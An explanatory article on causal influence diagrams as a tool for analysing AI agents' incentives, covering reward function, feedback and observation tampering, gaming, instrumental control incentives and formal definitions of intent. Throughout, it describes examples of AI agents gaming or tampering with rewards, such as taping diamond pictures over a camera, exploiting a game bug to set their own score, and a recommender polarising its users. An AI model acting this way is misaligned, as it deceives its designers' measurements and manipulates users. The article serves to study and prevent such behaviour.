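# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to tamper with rewards and observations

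## What is a causal influence diagram, and what counts as tampering?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what a decision-maker chooses, what it is trying to maximise, and whatever else matters to the outcome. Its arrows show which of these affect which others, and what the decision-maker knows when it chooses. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an AI system would gain by influencing, given how its designers reward it. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to maximise the total. An agent whose actions can affect the mechanism that produces the reward may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. Researchers call this reward tampering.

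Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work through the problem on a small grid of squares that holds an agent, some rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the next square. At each time step it receives

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds in the goal area, and they intend the agent to get a high score by pushing them there. Two changes to the grid give the agent other ways to score highly. If the grid includes squares that set the reward for rocks and diamonds, the agent can step on them until rocks earn reward too. If the reward depends on a camera's picture of the goal area, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds over the lens.

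The number the agent receives is the *observed reward*. The number it would receive if the whole process worked as its designers meant is the *intended reward*. Between the world and the number stands the *implemented reward function*, typically a program on a nearby computer, which turns information about the world into observed reward. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t, Θₜ for the setting of the implemented reward function at that time, and Θ* for the setting the designers intended. Then

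observed reward: Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward: Rₜ* = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

If the goal area contains one diamond and three rocks, the intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2. An agent that has first set the values of a diamond and a rock both to +1 observes a reward of 4 for the same arrangement. Textbook reinforcement learning does not account for this difference, because it assumes that a designer can assign rewards so that maximizing them amounts to completing the task.

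### Nodes and arrows

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness app as an example. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake to make the user as fit as possible. The recommendation is a *decision node*, drawn as a square or rectangle. The user's fitness is a *utility node*, drawn as a diamond or octagon, whose value the agent maximises. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected sum. Everything else is a *chance node*, usually drawn as a circle. In this example, the chance nodes are the user's physical activity and the step count on their fitness tracker.

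Solid arrows lead into chance and utility nodes and represent causal influence. Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness, and calorie intake affects fitness. A dotted arrow into a decision is an *information link* from something the agent knows when it chooses. The app has an information link from the step count but none from physical activity, so its recommendation can depend on the steps but not directly on the activity behind them. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started.

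An arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y directly, although the rule that produces Y could still ignore X. If there is no arrow, X cannot affect Y directly. A diagram on its own can therefore rule out a route of influence, but it cannot prove that one variable actually affects another.

Older influence diagrams did not need causal arrows. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013), a 1994 conference paper that went online much later, with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks. An ordinary influence diagram's arrows record only probabilistic dependence, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any given flip, switching the bet changes whether the bettor wins. Heckerman and Shachter therefore require that once a variable's parents (the nodes with arrows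 into it) have taken their values, no change of decision can alter the variable. Under that rule, the diagram needs the arrow from bet to win. The 2019 work on incentives also requires every other arrow in the diagram to be causal, including those with no decision upstream.

The modeller also has to choose the variables, which is harder than it looks. Decision analysts apply a "clarity test" to each candidate, asking whether a clairvoyant who sees past, present and future could say what value the variable takes. "Cardiovascular status" fails until somebody defines it more precisely, for instance as the average diameter of the main coronary arteries on a given date. "The user's opinion" and "the intended reward function", which both appear in diagrams of AI systems, seem at least as hard to define.

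### From a graph to a causal model

The fitness diagram has no numbers in it. To make predictions from a diagram, researchers add a *structural causal model*, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, write it as ⟨E, V, F, P⟩. V is the set of variables the model explains. E contains a background factor for each of these variables, covering whatever the model leaves out. F contains a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its parents and its background factor. P is a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another. All the randomness is in E, so once the background factors are fixed, the functions determine every variable in V.

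An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function as it was, so only X and variables downstream of it can change. This differs from merely observing that X = x. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on, and is green with probability 30% if it is off. Seeing green grass should therefore raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30), or about 59%. Painting the grass green provides no evidence about the sprinkler, so do(grass = green) leaves that probability at 30%. The joint probabilities alone cannot determine the effect of painting the grass, because they are equally consistent with an arrow from grass to sprinkler, in which case the paint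 would change the probability that the sprinkler was on.

A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) is a causal influence diagram together with the background factors, their probabilities, and a function for every variable except the decision. The agent supplies the missing function, its policy π, which maps its observations to a choice. The policy can also depend on a background factor of its own, which allows the agent to randomise. Adding π to the other functions gives ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, which is an ordinary structural causal model, so do(X = x) has its usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

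*Agent Incentives* applies this to a system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinion, and posts and opinion together affect how much the user clicks. Once the system has a policy, do(posts = apolitical) overrides it, and the model gives the opinion the user would then have formed. The model can also give the number of clicks that would follow if the user saw the posts the policy actually picked but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because it puts one hypothetical inside another. It isolates the part of the posts' effect on clicks that runs through opinion. The paper uses nested counterfactuals to define an instrumental control incentive, which is roughly a reason for the agent to influence a variable.

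The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this use of exact functions. A modeller who knows only probabilities has to invent deterministic rules to fit them, and the choice of rules can change the answer to a counterfactual question. His objection is fair for any particular number computed from such a model, but it matters less in the study of incentives, where researchers mostly reason from the graph without writing the functions down.

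The most important diagram for reward tampering represents a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a diagram with two actions, the states S₁, S₂ and S₃ are in a row, with a solid arrow from each to the next. Each state also has a solid arrow up to its reward, R₁, R₂ or R₃. Action A₁ is below and between S₁ and S₂, with a dotted information link from S₁ and a solid arrow to S₂. Action A₂ is placed and connected in the same way between S₂ and S₃. The actions are decision nodes, the rewards are utility nodes and the states are chance nodes.

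The arrows from A₁ lead to later rewards by several routes. One is A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area and the reward goes up. Another is A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the diamond is still there a step later. A third, A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, passes through the agent's next choice. No route leads from A₁ to R₁, which the agent has already received.

If the agent does not know the reward function, the modeller adds a chance node Θ with a solid arrow to every reward and no information link to any action. Earlier rewards then become evidence about Θ, so A₂ gets information links from them. (*Agent Incentives*, which deals with single decisions, forbids arrows out of utility nodes. The 2019 paper allows them because processes like this one are awkward to draw without them.) In both versions of the diagram, the agent cannot change the reward function. No arrow runs from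 an action to Θ, and in the simpler diagram the reward function is not a node but part of the rule that determines rewards from states. To represent reward function tampering, the modeller must make the implemented reward function a variable that actions can change.

### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams date from 1973, when Howard, Matheson and colleagues used them to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting, as they recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006). There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. According to Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, the first full descriptions were a 1976 report by Miller and colleagues and a 1984 chapter by Howard and Matheson. In a retrospective note, *Influence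 Diagrams*, Pearl calls their effect on automated reasoning mild and attributes this to missing formal foundations. Researchers in that field built on Bayesian networks instead, and Pearl's theory of causation developed around similar graphs. Heckerman and Shachter joined the two lines of work and defined the term "causal influence diagram". In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, they argued that influence diagrams in a suitable form are as expressive as Pearl's structural equations. Dawid proposed what is now called the SCIM in 2002, under the name "functional influence diagram", and Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003.

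Until 2019, analysts used these diagrams on behalf of the decision-maker, looking for observations that an optimal choice could ignore, mainly to find that choice faster. *Understanding Agent Incentives* (2019) instead used the same graphs to study the behaviour of a system that somebody else has trained. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drew the main proposals for safe general AI in the same notation so that readers could compare their assumptions. Researchers still use the diagrams. *MONA* (2025) applies them to a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the problems that researchers have since modelled with these frameworks.

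### Gaming and tampering

*Gaming* means reaching outcomes that an unaltered reward function scores too highly. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to loop through three targets for points rather than finish the race. The designers' original scoring rule, which nothing had altered, gave more points for circling than for racing.

*Reward function tampering* is improper influence on the implemented reward function, its output or its updates. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable hypothetical agent could use it to give itself the maximum score. Only improper influence counts, because users often want to correct the reward function, and an agent that waits for the correction has done nothing wrong. To identify improper influence, Everitt,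 Hutter and colleagues list the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

Designers often train a reward function on human judgements because they cannot write a good one by hand. *Feedback tampering* is reward function tampering that works through those judgements, or through any other data or updates from which the reward function is learned. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a content recommender that earns reward when users "like" its posts. Users see a post before they rate it, so the posts can affect the users themselves, and a recommender that makes its users more emotional may get more likes. They say it is unclear whether current recommenders manipulate people. They also mention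 a summary that sounds credible and gets a good rating despite missing the key points. This is closer to gaming, because the summary doesn't change the rater's standards.

*Observation tampering*, which the technical papers call RF-input tampering, is improper influence on the information that the reward function receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Here too some influence is harmless, as when an agent turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore count it as tampering when the agent pushes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. They specify task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph of a diamond in front of it still accurately shows what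 is in front of it, but not whether a real diamond is there.

The literature is inconsistent about where gaming ends and tampering begins. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* divides reward hacking into gaming a misspecified reward function and tampering with the function by changing it. The introduction to the 2021 paper also keeps gaming separate from reward tampering, but a later section calls observation tampering "a specific variety of gaming". The taped-over lens fits both descriptions. It is gaming because the program that counts diamonds is untouched and gives too much reward for a picture of one, but it is also tampering because the link between the goal area and the camera's image is broken. Which description applies depends on whether "the measure" means the program alone or the program together with its camera.

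A causal influence diagram distinguishes an agent that chooses among outcomes under a fixed measure from one that changes the measure, by showing the paths through which reward arrives. One path runs through diamonds in the goal area, and another runs through an altered payment rule or an altered picture. But the modeller has to label the nodes before anyone can tell these paths apart, because the squares that hold the payment rule are otherwise like any others. An agent that steps on them to make rocks valuable is tampering if the modeller has labelled them the implemented reward function, but has found a clever strategy if they are labelled part of the game. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from a standard Markov decision process alone whether an agent has tampered with its reward function.

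## Which variables does an agent have reason to control?

Once a modeller has drawn a causal influence diagram and labelled its nodes, the next step is to work out which of them the agent would gain by influencing. Decision analysts had a concept for this long before anyone applied it to AI systems. A variable X has positive *value of control* if the decision-maker could reach a higher expected utility by deciding how X behaves. Shachter and Heckerman described this value as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control X. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

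max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

Here U is the agent's total utility, π is its policy, and g is a new function for X that uses the same parents and background factor as the old one. U_g is the total utility when g replaces the old function.

The wizard can do more than force X to a fixed value. The fitness app, for example, sees a step count and recommends a calorie intake. Forcing the count to read 10,000 every day would not help the app, because the number would no longer carry any information about the user, but making the counter more accurate would. The step count can therefore have value of control even though the app gains nothing from any fixed reading.

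In their first account of incentives, published in 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that an agent has an *intervention incentive* on X if X has positive value of control. They proved that a modeller can check for one using the graph alone. The modeller first deletes the information links that an optimal policy never needs. For example, if the app already sees the step count, it never needs a walking distance estimated from that count. The graph then admits an intervention incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, leads from X to a utility node.

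### Why value of control is too broad

Many variables that the agent cannot influence pass this test. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could bring that about. An account of incentives should help predict what an agent will do, and a list of everything the agent would welcome does little to help with that.

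The same problem arises with *counterfactual oracles*, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for safer question-answering systems. Suppose that designers reward a system for correct predictions and that people read its answers. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction true, so the system can earn reward by influencing the world instead of forecasting it. In Armstrong's scheme, a coin toss decides whether people read each answer. On heads, they read it and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the facts and sets the reward. There is then no arrow from the answer to the state of the world, but there is still one from the state of the world to the reward, so the state of the world still has an intervention incentive. Everitt and colleagues had to add, in words, that the system cannot act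 on it.

They chose the word "intervention" over "control" because they thought an incentive to control should apply only to things the agent can influence. They also had a reason to include variables the agent cannot influence in the diagram, because a diagram is only an approximation and an agent may find a bug that gives it an influence the modeller never drew. This argument has some force for reward tampering. In the Markov decision process with an unknown reward function Θ, no action can affect Θ, but Θ still has value of control, so a modeller who checks for it will learn that the reward function needs protection. The narrower concept that replaced the intervention incentive does not identify Θ as a concern unless someone adds an arrow showing that the agent can influence it.

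### The instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues limited the wizard to values of X that the agent's own decision could produce. One of their examples is a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online. Attendance and student illness both affect test results, but the lecturer's decision can change only attendance. Everitt and colleagues renamed the resulting concept the *instrumental control incentive* in 2021. It is present on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is an observation o that the agent might receive and an alternative decision d such that

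E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where both expectations assume that the agent follows π*. The 2021 definition leaves "for some d" unstated and fixes the observation before it considers the policies. For a single decision this makes no difference, because an optimal policy is then just an optimal choice for each observation.

The term U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual. A modeller with a complete SCIM could compute it as follows:

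1. Draw values for all the background factors, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Let the policy choose, and record its decision and the resulting utility, U.
3. Put the alternative d in place of the policy's decision. Record the value that X now takes, X_d, and ignore everything else that changes.
4. Restore the policy's decision, force X to the value X_d, and compute the utility again. The result is U_{X_d}.

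In the last step, X takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d, while the policy's decision still affects utility through every path that avoids X. The two expectations are the averages of U and U_{X_d} over the background factors consistent with the observation o.

In a made-up example, a recommender chooses between neutral posts, which earn 5 clicks, and polarising posts, which earn 4. Polarising posts also make the user's opinions extreme, and a user with extreme opinions clicks 3 more times, whichever type of post they see.

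| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 5 | 8 |
| Polarising posts | 4 | 7 |

The recommender cannot get 8 clicks, because neutral posts leave opinions moderate. It does best by showing polarising posts, which earn 7. Now let d be neutral posts. The user's opinions would then be moderate, and polarising posts earn only 4 clicks from such a user. Since 4 differs from 7, and showing polarising posts is the only optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

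If extreme opinions add no clicks, the agent's best choice is to show neutral posts, which score 5. If the user saw those posts but held the opinions that polarising posts would have caused, the score would still be 5, so the agent has no incentive to control the user's opinions.

Statisticians already had a name for the gap between 7 and 4. It is a *natural indirect effect*, in Pearl's terminology. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) credits the idea to Robins and Greenland and sets out the formulas for an exposure that is present (1) or absent (0), an outcome Y and an intermediate variable M:

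natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

In the clicks example, the exposure is polarising posts and M is opinion. The indirect effect is 7 − 4 = 3 and the direct effect is 4 − 5 = −1, so the total effect of switching from neutral to polarising posts is 7 − 5 = 2. Polarising posts would get fewer clicks than neutral ones if the user's opinion stayed the same, and they get more only because they change it. An instrumental control incentive is present when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero indirect effect through X.

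The definition only requires the two expectations to differ. It does not matter which is larger, and this has consequences that are easy to miss. Suppose that extreme opinions add only half a click. Neutral posts then win by 5 to 4.5, and the recommender leaves the user's opinions alone. The incentive is still present, because neutral posts would earn 5.5 clicks from a user with extreme opinions. Or suppose that extreme opinions cost 3 clicks. Neutral posts win again and the incentive is again present, but this time the recommender has reason to keep opinions moderate. An instrumental control incentive on X therefore means that the agent's utility depends on what its decision does to X. It does not mean that the agent will change X, let alone in a harmful direction. (Whether an agent intends a change is a separate question with its own definitions, and side effects do not count as instrumental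 control at all.)

### Reading the incentive from the graph

Computing these quantities requires a complete model, which designers rarely have. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone is enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node through X. The modeller does not have to delete information links first, because they lead into the decision and cannot be part of a path that starts there.

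The diagram of a content recommender contains the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions, the posts, the opinions that the posts have influenced, and the clicks. Everything except the posts can have positive value of control. The system decides which posts to show, and only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from that decision to the clicks, so these are the only variables it can have an incentive to control. Its incentive to control the clicks is unsurprising, because it maximises them, but its incentive to control the influenced opinions would worry a designer.

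An agent has no incentive to control X if no directed path runs from its decision through X to its utility. In that case, either no directed path runs from the decision to X or none runs from X to utility, since two such paths would join to form a path through X.

- If the decision cannot reach X, then X takes the same value under d as under the policy. Forcing X to a value it already has changes nothing, so U_{X_d} = U.
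- If X cannot reach any utility node, then forcing X to any value at all leaves utility as it was, and again U_{X_d} = U.

The two quantities are equal for every setting of the background factors, so their averages are equal whatever the agent has observed.

This argument does not require the policy to be optimal, although Everitt and colleagues listed perfect rationality as one of their unrealistic assumptions in their 2019 paper. If the path is missing, even a half-trained agent cannot gain or lose through X.

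For the converse, suppose that the path exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. Under the alternative d = 0, X would have been 0, and the variables after X would have copied that 0 to the utility. So U_{X_d} = 0 while U = 1, and this model has the incentive.

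The converse guarantees only that *some* model with the graph has the incentive. The proof constructs such a model for the purpose, and the model of a real system may differ from it. Both versions of the clicks example have the same graph, with arrows from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks and from posts to clicks, but only the version with the bonus for extreme opinions has an incentive on opinion. A modeller can therefore use a graph to rule out an incentive, but needs the functions or experiments to establish that one is present.

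It would help to know how often a graph admits an incentive that the real system lacks. Meek showed in 1995 that if a causal graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost every probability distribution that fits the graph. Everitt and colleagues thought this result could probably be adapted to incentives. Five years later, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) still listed the question as open. Even a proof would show only that an effect of exactly zero is rare. The incentive could still be tiny, since one worth a thousandth of a click satisfies the definition as well as one worth three clicks.

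### What the criterion leaves out

The criterion shows whether an incentive can be present, but not how strong it is. If two recommender designs both have a path through opinion, the graph gives no reason to prefer either, even if one would gain a great deal from polarising its users and the other almost nothing. Carey thinks the criterion is most useful when experts know which variables affect which, but not by how much. If they know less, they cannot draw the graph, and if they have abundant experimental data, they may be able to measure the safety property they care about directly, without an incentive concept.

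Causal influence diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change. An early event, such as whether an agent obtains the password to a computer, can determine which later variables affect one another. Decision trees and game trees represent such cases more flexibly, though less compactly. A modeller can still use a diagram by drawing every arrow that might apply, but the graph will then rule out fewer incentives.

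A missing arrow is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because it can hide an incentive that exists. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can give the same joint probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives, because one of them omits the arrow from X to utility. They say the problem is less severe when designers analyse their own system, since the arrows often follow from how they built the agent and its objective. This argument is more convincing for a recommender's intended objective than for tampering, where the route to higher reward may be a bug that nobody designed.

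The definition uses the true causal model, but an agent acts on what it has learned. If the agent wrongly believes that some action will raise its reward, it may take that action even though no path exists.

The result can also depend on what the modeller treats as the decision and the utility. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, involving Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The obvious diagram has the action as the decision and the real reward as the utility. The action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the graph admits an incentive on the next state. But a modeller could also treat the agent as the part of the program that picks the highest estimate. The utility is then the estimate itself, which the program computes from the current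 state and the action. The next state is no longer on the path from the decision to the utility, so the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same program with the same behaviour, and any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward in the second case. Carey says more work is needed to reduce this dependence on modelling choices. Until then, a diagram without an incentive is reassuring only if its decision and utility nodes describe what training optimises.

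*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for placing the utility nodes. It starts from a suitable causal graph and a list of the variables that contribute value of their own. For each listed variable, it creates a utility node with arrows from that variable and from the variables it directly affects. Other variables, such as opinion in the clicks example, get no utility node, although they may still matter through their effects. The algorithm takes the causal graph and the values as given, so it does not settle which description of the Q-learner is right.

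### Several variables and several decisions

An agent can have an incentive to control two variables together without having one on either alone. Suppose a reward program outputs 1 if at least one of two cameras shows a diamond, and a single action puts false pictures of a diamond over both lenses. Without that action, neither camera shows a diamond. If only the first camera had stayed clear, the false picture on the second would still have produced a reward of 1, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the first camera's image. The same reasoning applies to the second. But if both had stayed clear, the reward would have been 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the pair. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables to cover such cases, and proves that a graph admits an incentive on a set if and only if at least one member lies on a directed path from the decision to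 utility. The graph test for single variables already flags both images here, since each lies on such a path, but a designer who measured the incentive on each image separately would find none.

Most reinforcement learning involves many decisions, and the incentive at one of them can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a two-dial combination lock that opens when both dials are set to 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens. It has an incentive to control the second dial only if it has set the first to 9, because otherwise the lock will stay shut whatever it does. An agent that is still learning may therefore lack an incentive that it will have once it is competent, so a test early in training could miss it.

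To deal with this, Carey defines four versions of the incentive at a given decision. It may be present

- whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions,
- under every optimal policy,
- under at least one optimal policy, or
- under at least one policy of any kind.

Each of the four versions of the incentive implies the next. The lock has the incentive under every optimal policy but not under every policy. To rule out all four versions at once, a modeller can turn every other decision into a chance node and apply the single-decision criterion. If no path runs from the remaining decision through X to utility, none of the four is present.

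In the diagram of a Markov decision process, paths through the agent's later choices count when identifying possible incentives. The path A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ is enough for the graph to admit an incentive at A₁ on the second action, the third state and the third reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward lies on some path of this kind.

*MONA* applies the criterion to one action at a time to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with its own method, which trains each action only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Because the method leaves out later rewards, every path from the action to utility goes through the state it produces at that step, and the paper proves that there is no control incentive on later states or rewards. The theorem also states that an ordinary agent *has* a control incentive on all of them, but the criterion shows only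 that the ordinary diagram admits those incentives. MONA's safety argument depends on the absence of control incentives under its own method, which a graph can establish.

Even a conclusion that an agent has no incentive to control a variable is less secure when there are several agents. If another player observes an agent's policy and responds to it, the policy can affect that player through a path missing from the original graph. Carey warns that the single-agent criterion could then rule out an incentive that exists. It could also allow an incentive that doesn't exist, because assuming that the other players are rational limits their behaviour and may exclude incentives that the graph alone would allow. He leaves the full analysis to future work. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) addresses a related design problem, giving a sound and complete characterisation of causal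 interventions in games and using it to evaluate incentive structures and modify them to meet a specification.

The most recent extension concerns agents that face the same kind of problem repeatedly. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Sebastian Benthall and Alan Lujan add to a SCIM limits on which decisions are available in which circumstances. They also allow input variables that have no function or probability distribution of their own, so that small models can be joined into larger ones. Linking a model's outputs back to its inputs and adding a discount factor, which sets how much future utility counts, produces a *structural causal decision process* that repeats each period.

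Such a process can represent an agent with an imperfect memory. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer cannot tell permanent changes in income from temporary ones. The consumer keeps a running estimate, chooses how accurately to remember it, and pays more for greater accuracy. The usual treatment of problems with hidden information instead assumes that the agent keeps an ideal summary of everything it has observed.

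Benthall and Lujan's theorems are about combining these models and solving them efficiently, not about incentives. But Carey's method for ruling out incentives should still work if the modeller draws the process over a fixed number of periods, since the result is an ordinary graph without cycles. In the consumer example, a path leads from the choice of accuracy through the remembered estimate to later spending and utility, so the agent may have an incentive to control its own memory.

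## Does the framework separate a means from a side effect?

An agent can spoil a measurement to raise its reward, or as a side effect of doing something else. On the grid with the camera, it might tape pictures of diamonds over the lens for the reward. It might also knock the camera sideways while pushing a diamond past it, and gain nothing from the knock. If the designer stops rewarding false pictures, the agent has no reason to tape the lens, but it could still knock the camera while moving diamonds.

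An instrumental control incentive covers only the taped lens, because it requires some of the decision's effect on utility to pass through the variable. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a human example in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. In the diagram, a path runs from the fire through the payout to Bob's utility, but no path to his utility runs through the car. Bob therefore has no incentive to control what happens to the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

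The car is an easy case because no path leads from it to Bob's utility. Even when such a path exists, we can't infer the reason for a choice from an incentive. For example, the recommender shows neutral posts even though extreme opinions would add half a click.

### Intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define the reason for a choice as an effect that would make the choice pointless if it were going to happen anyway. Suppose an agent follows policy π when a worse policy π′ was available. To check whether the agent did so to influence X, the test gives π′ the value of X that π would have produced. If π′ now does at least as well as π, the influence on X was the reason. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not have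 burned it down if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would have if the car were already doomed, so the payout was his reason and the loss of the car was a side effect.

Carey calls this *additive intent*, because it adds a guaranteed effect to the worse policy. He also defines *subtractive intent*, which takes the effect away from the chosen policy:

additive: E_π′[U, with X as under π] ≥ E_π[U]

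subtractive: E_π[U, with X as under π′] ≤ E_π′[U]

In the clicks example, π shows polarising posts and gets 7 clicks, while π′ shows neutral posts and gets 5. If the user's opinions were going to become extreme anyway, neutral posts would get 5 + 3 = 8 clicks, which is at least 7, so there is additive intent. Polarising posts would get 4 + 0 = 4 clicks if they left the user's opinions moderate, which is at most 5, so there is also subtractive intent.

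The two tests agree here because extreme opinions add the same 3 clicks to both kinds of post. Suppose instead that users with extreme opinions give neutral posts only 2 clicks. Guaranteeing extreme opinions would then reduce the clicks on neutral posts, so there is no additive intent. But polarising posts would still get only 4 clicks from a moderate user, so the recommender shows them only because they change users' opinions. Subtractive intent gives the better answer here.

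An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't give for only one of these benefits. The definitions therefore allow a set of variables to pass the test together, as long as no smaller part of the set would pass. Without this last condition, the charity newsletter that Alice also receives would count as intended.

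This makes intent depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Suppose polarising posts earn 6 clicks from a moderate user and 9 from an extreme one. The recommender would show these posts even if they had no effect on opinion, since 6 is more than 5, and it doesn't intend to influence opinion under either test. If the modeller then replaces the direct arrow from posts to clicks with a path through a new node, the posts' immediate appeal, opinion and appeal pass both tests together, though neither passes alone. The recommender now intends to influence both, although the model predicts the same clicks.

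Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what a person intended can depend on which variables the model uses. In one of their cases, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, that person intended the death too.

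Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In one example, a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1 and pays an overhead of 1 for any programme. He chooses a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8 after overhead, over a rival that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. If 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, the rival would be worth 9, so compared with the rival he intended only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intended both the schools and the clinics, because doing nothing would be better than the programme only if both were guaranteed. Similarly, a modeller who asks whether an agent meant to tamper must choose whether to compare it with an agent that does the task honestly or with one that does nothing.

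### The agent's model and the true model

Intent depends on the agent's own model of the world, while an incentive depends on the true one. In a standard example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because in his model the pedestrian was somebody else. Similarly, an agent that has not discovered what tape does to a camera can have an incentive to control the picture without intending to, and an agent with a false belief about the camera can intend to control the picture without having an incentive to.

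Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision actually causes that outcome. This corrects a flaw in the earlier account, under which an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Suppose a video recommender earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, it intends the user's viewing only in cases where the user is asleep, whereas under the later one it intends only the viewing that its own choices cause.

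Since researchers can rarely inspect a trained system's causal model, the paper also proposes a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The test matches the definition based on beliefs if the system responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility. The paper applies the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. During training, it had collected coins as a side effect of reaching the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

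### Effects that are not a means

Both versions of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through X to utility. A graph therefore cannot show whether an agent intends to influence X or merely benefits from doing so. None of these concepts covers Alice's car. For such cases Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which compares optimal behaviour with a baseline policy π₀. The modeller chooses a function δ that measures the distance between two values of X, and a threshold c. The incentive is present if every optimal policy π satisfies

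E[δ(X_π, X_π₀)] > c

where X_π and X_π₀ are the values of X under the two policies. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. X does not have to lead to utility. The decision does have to affect utility, because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline.

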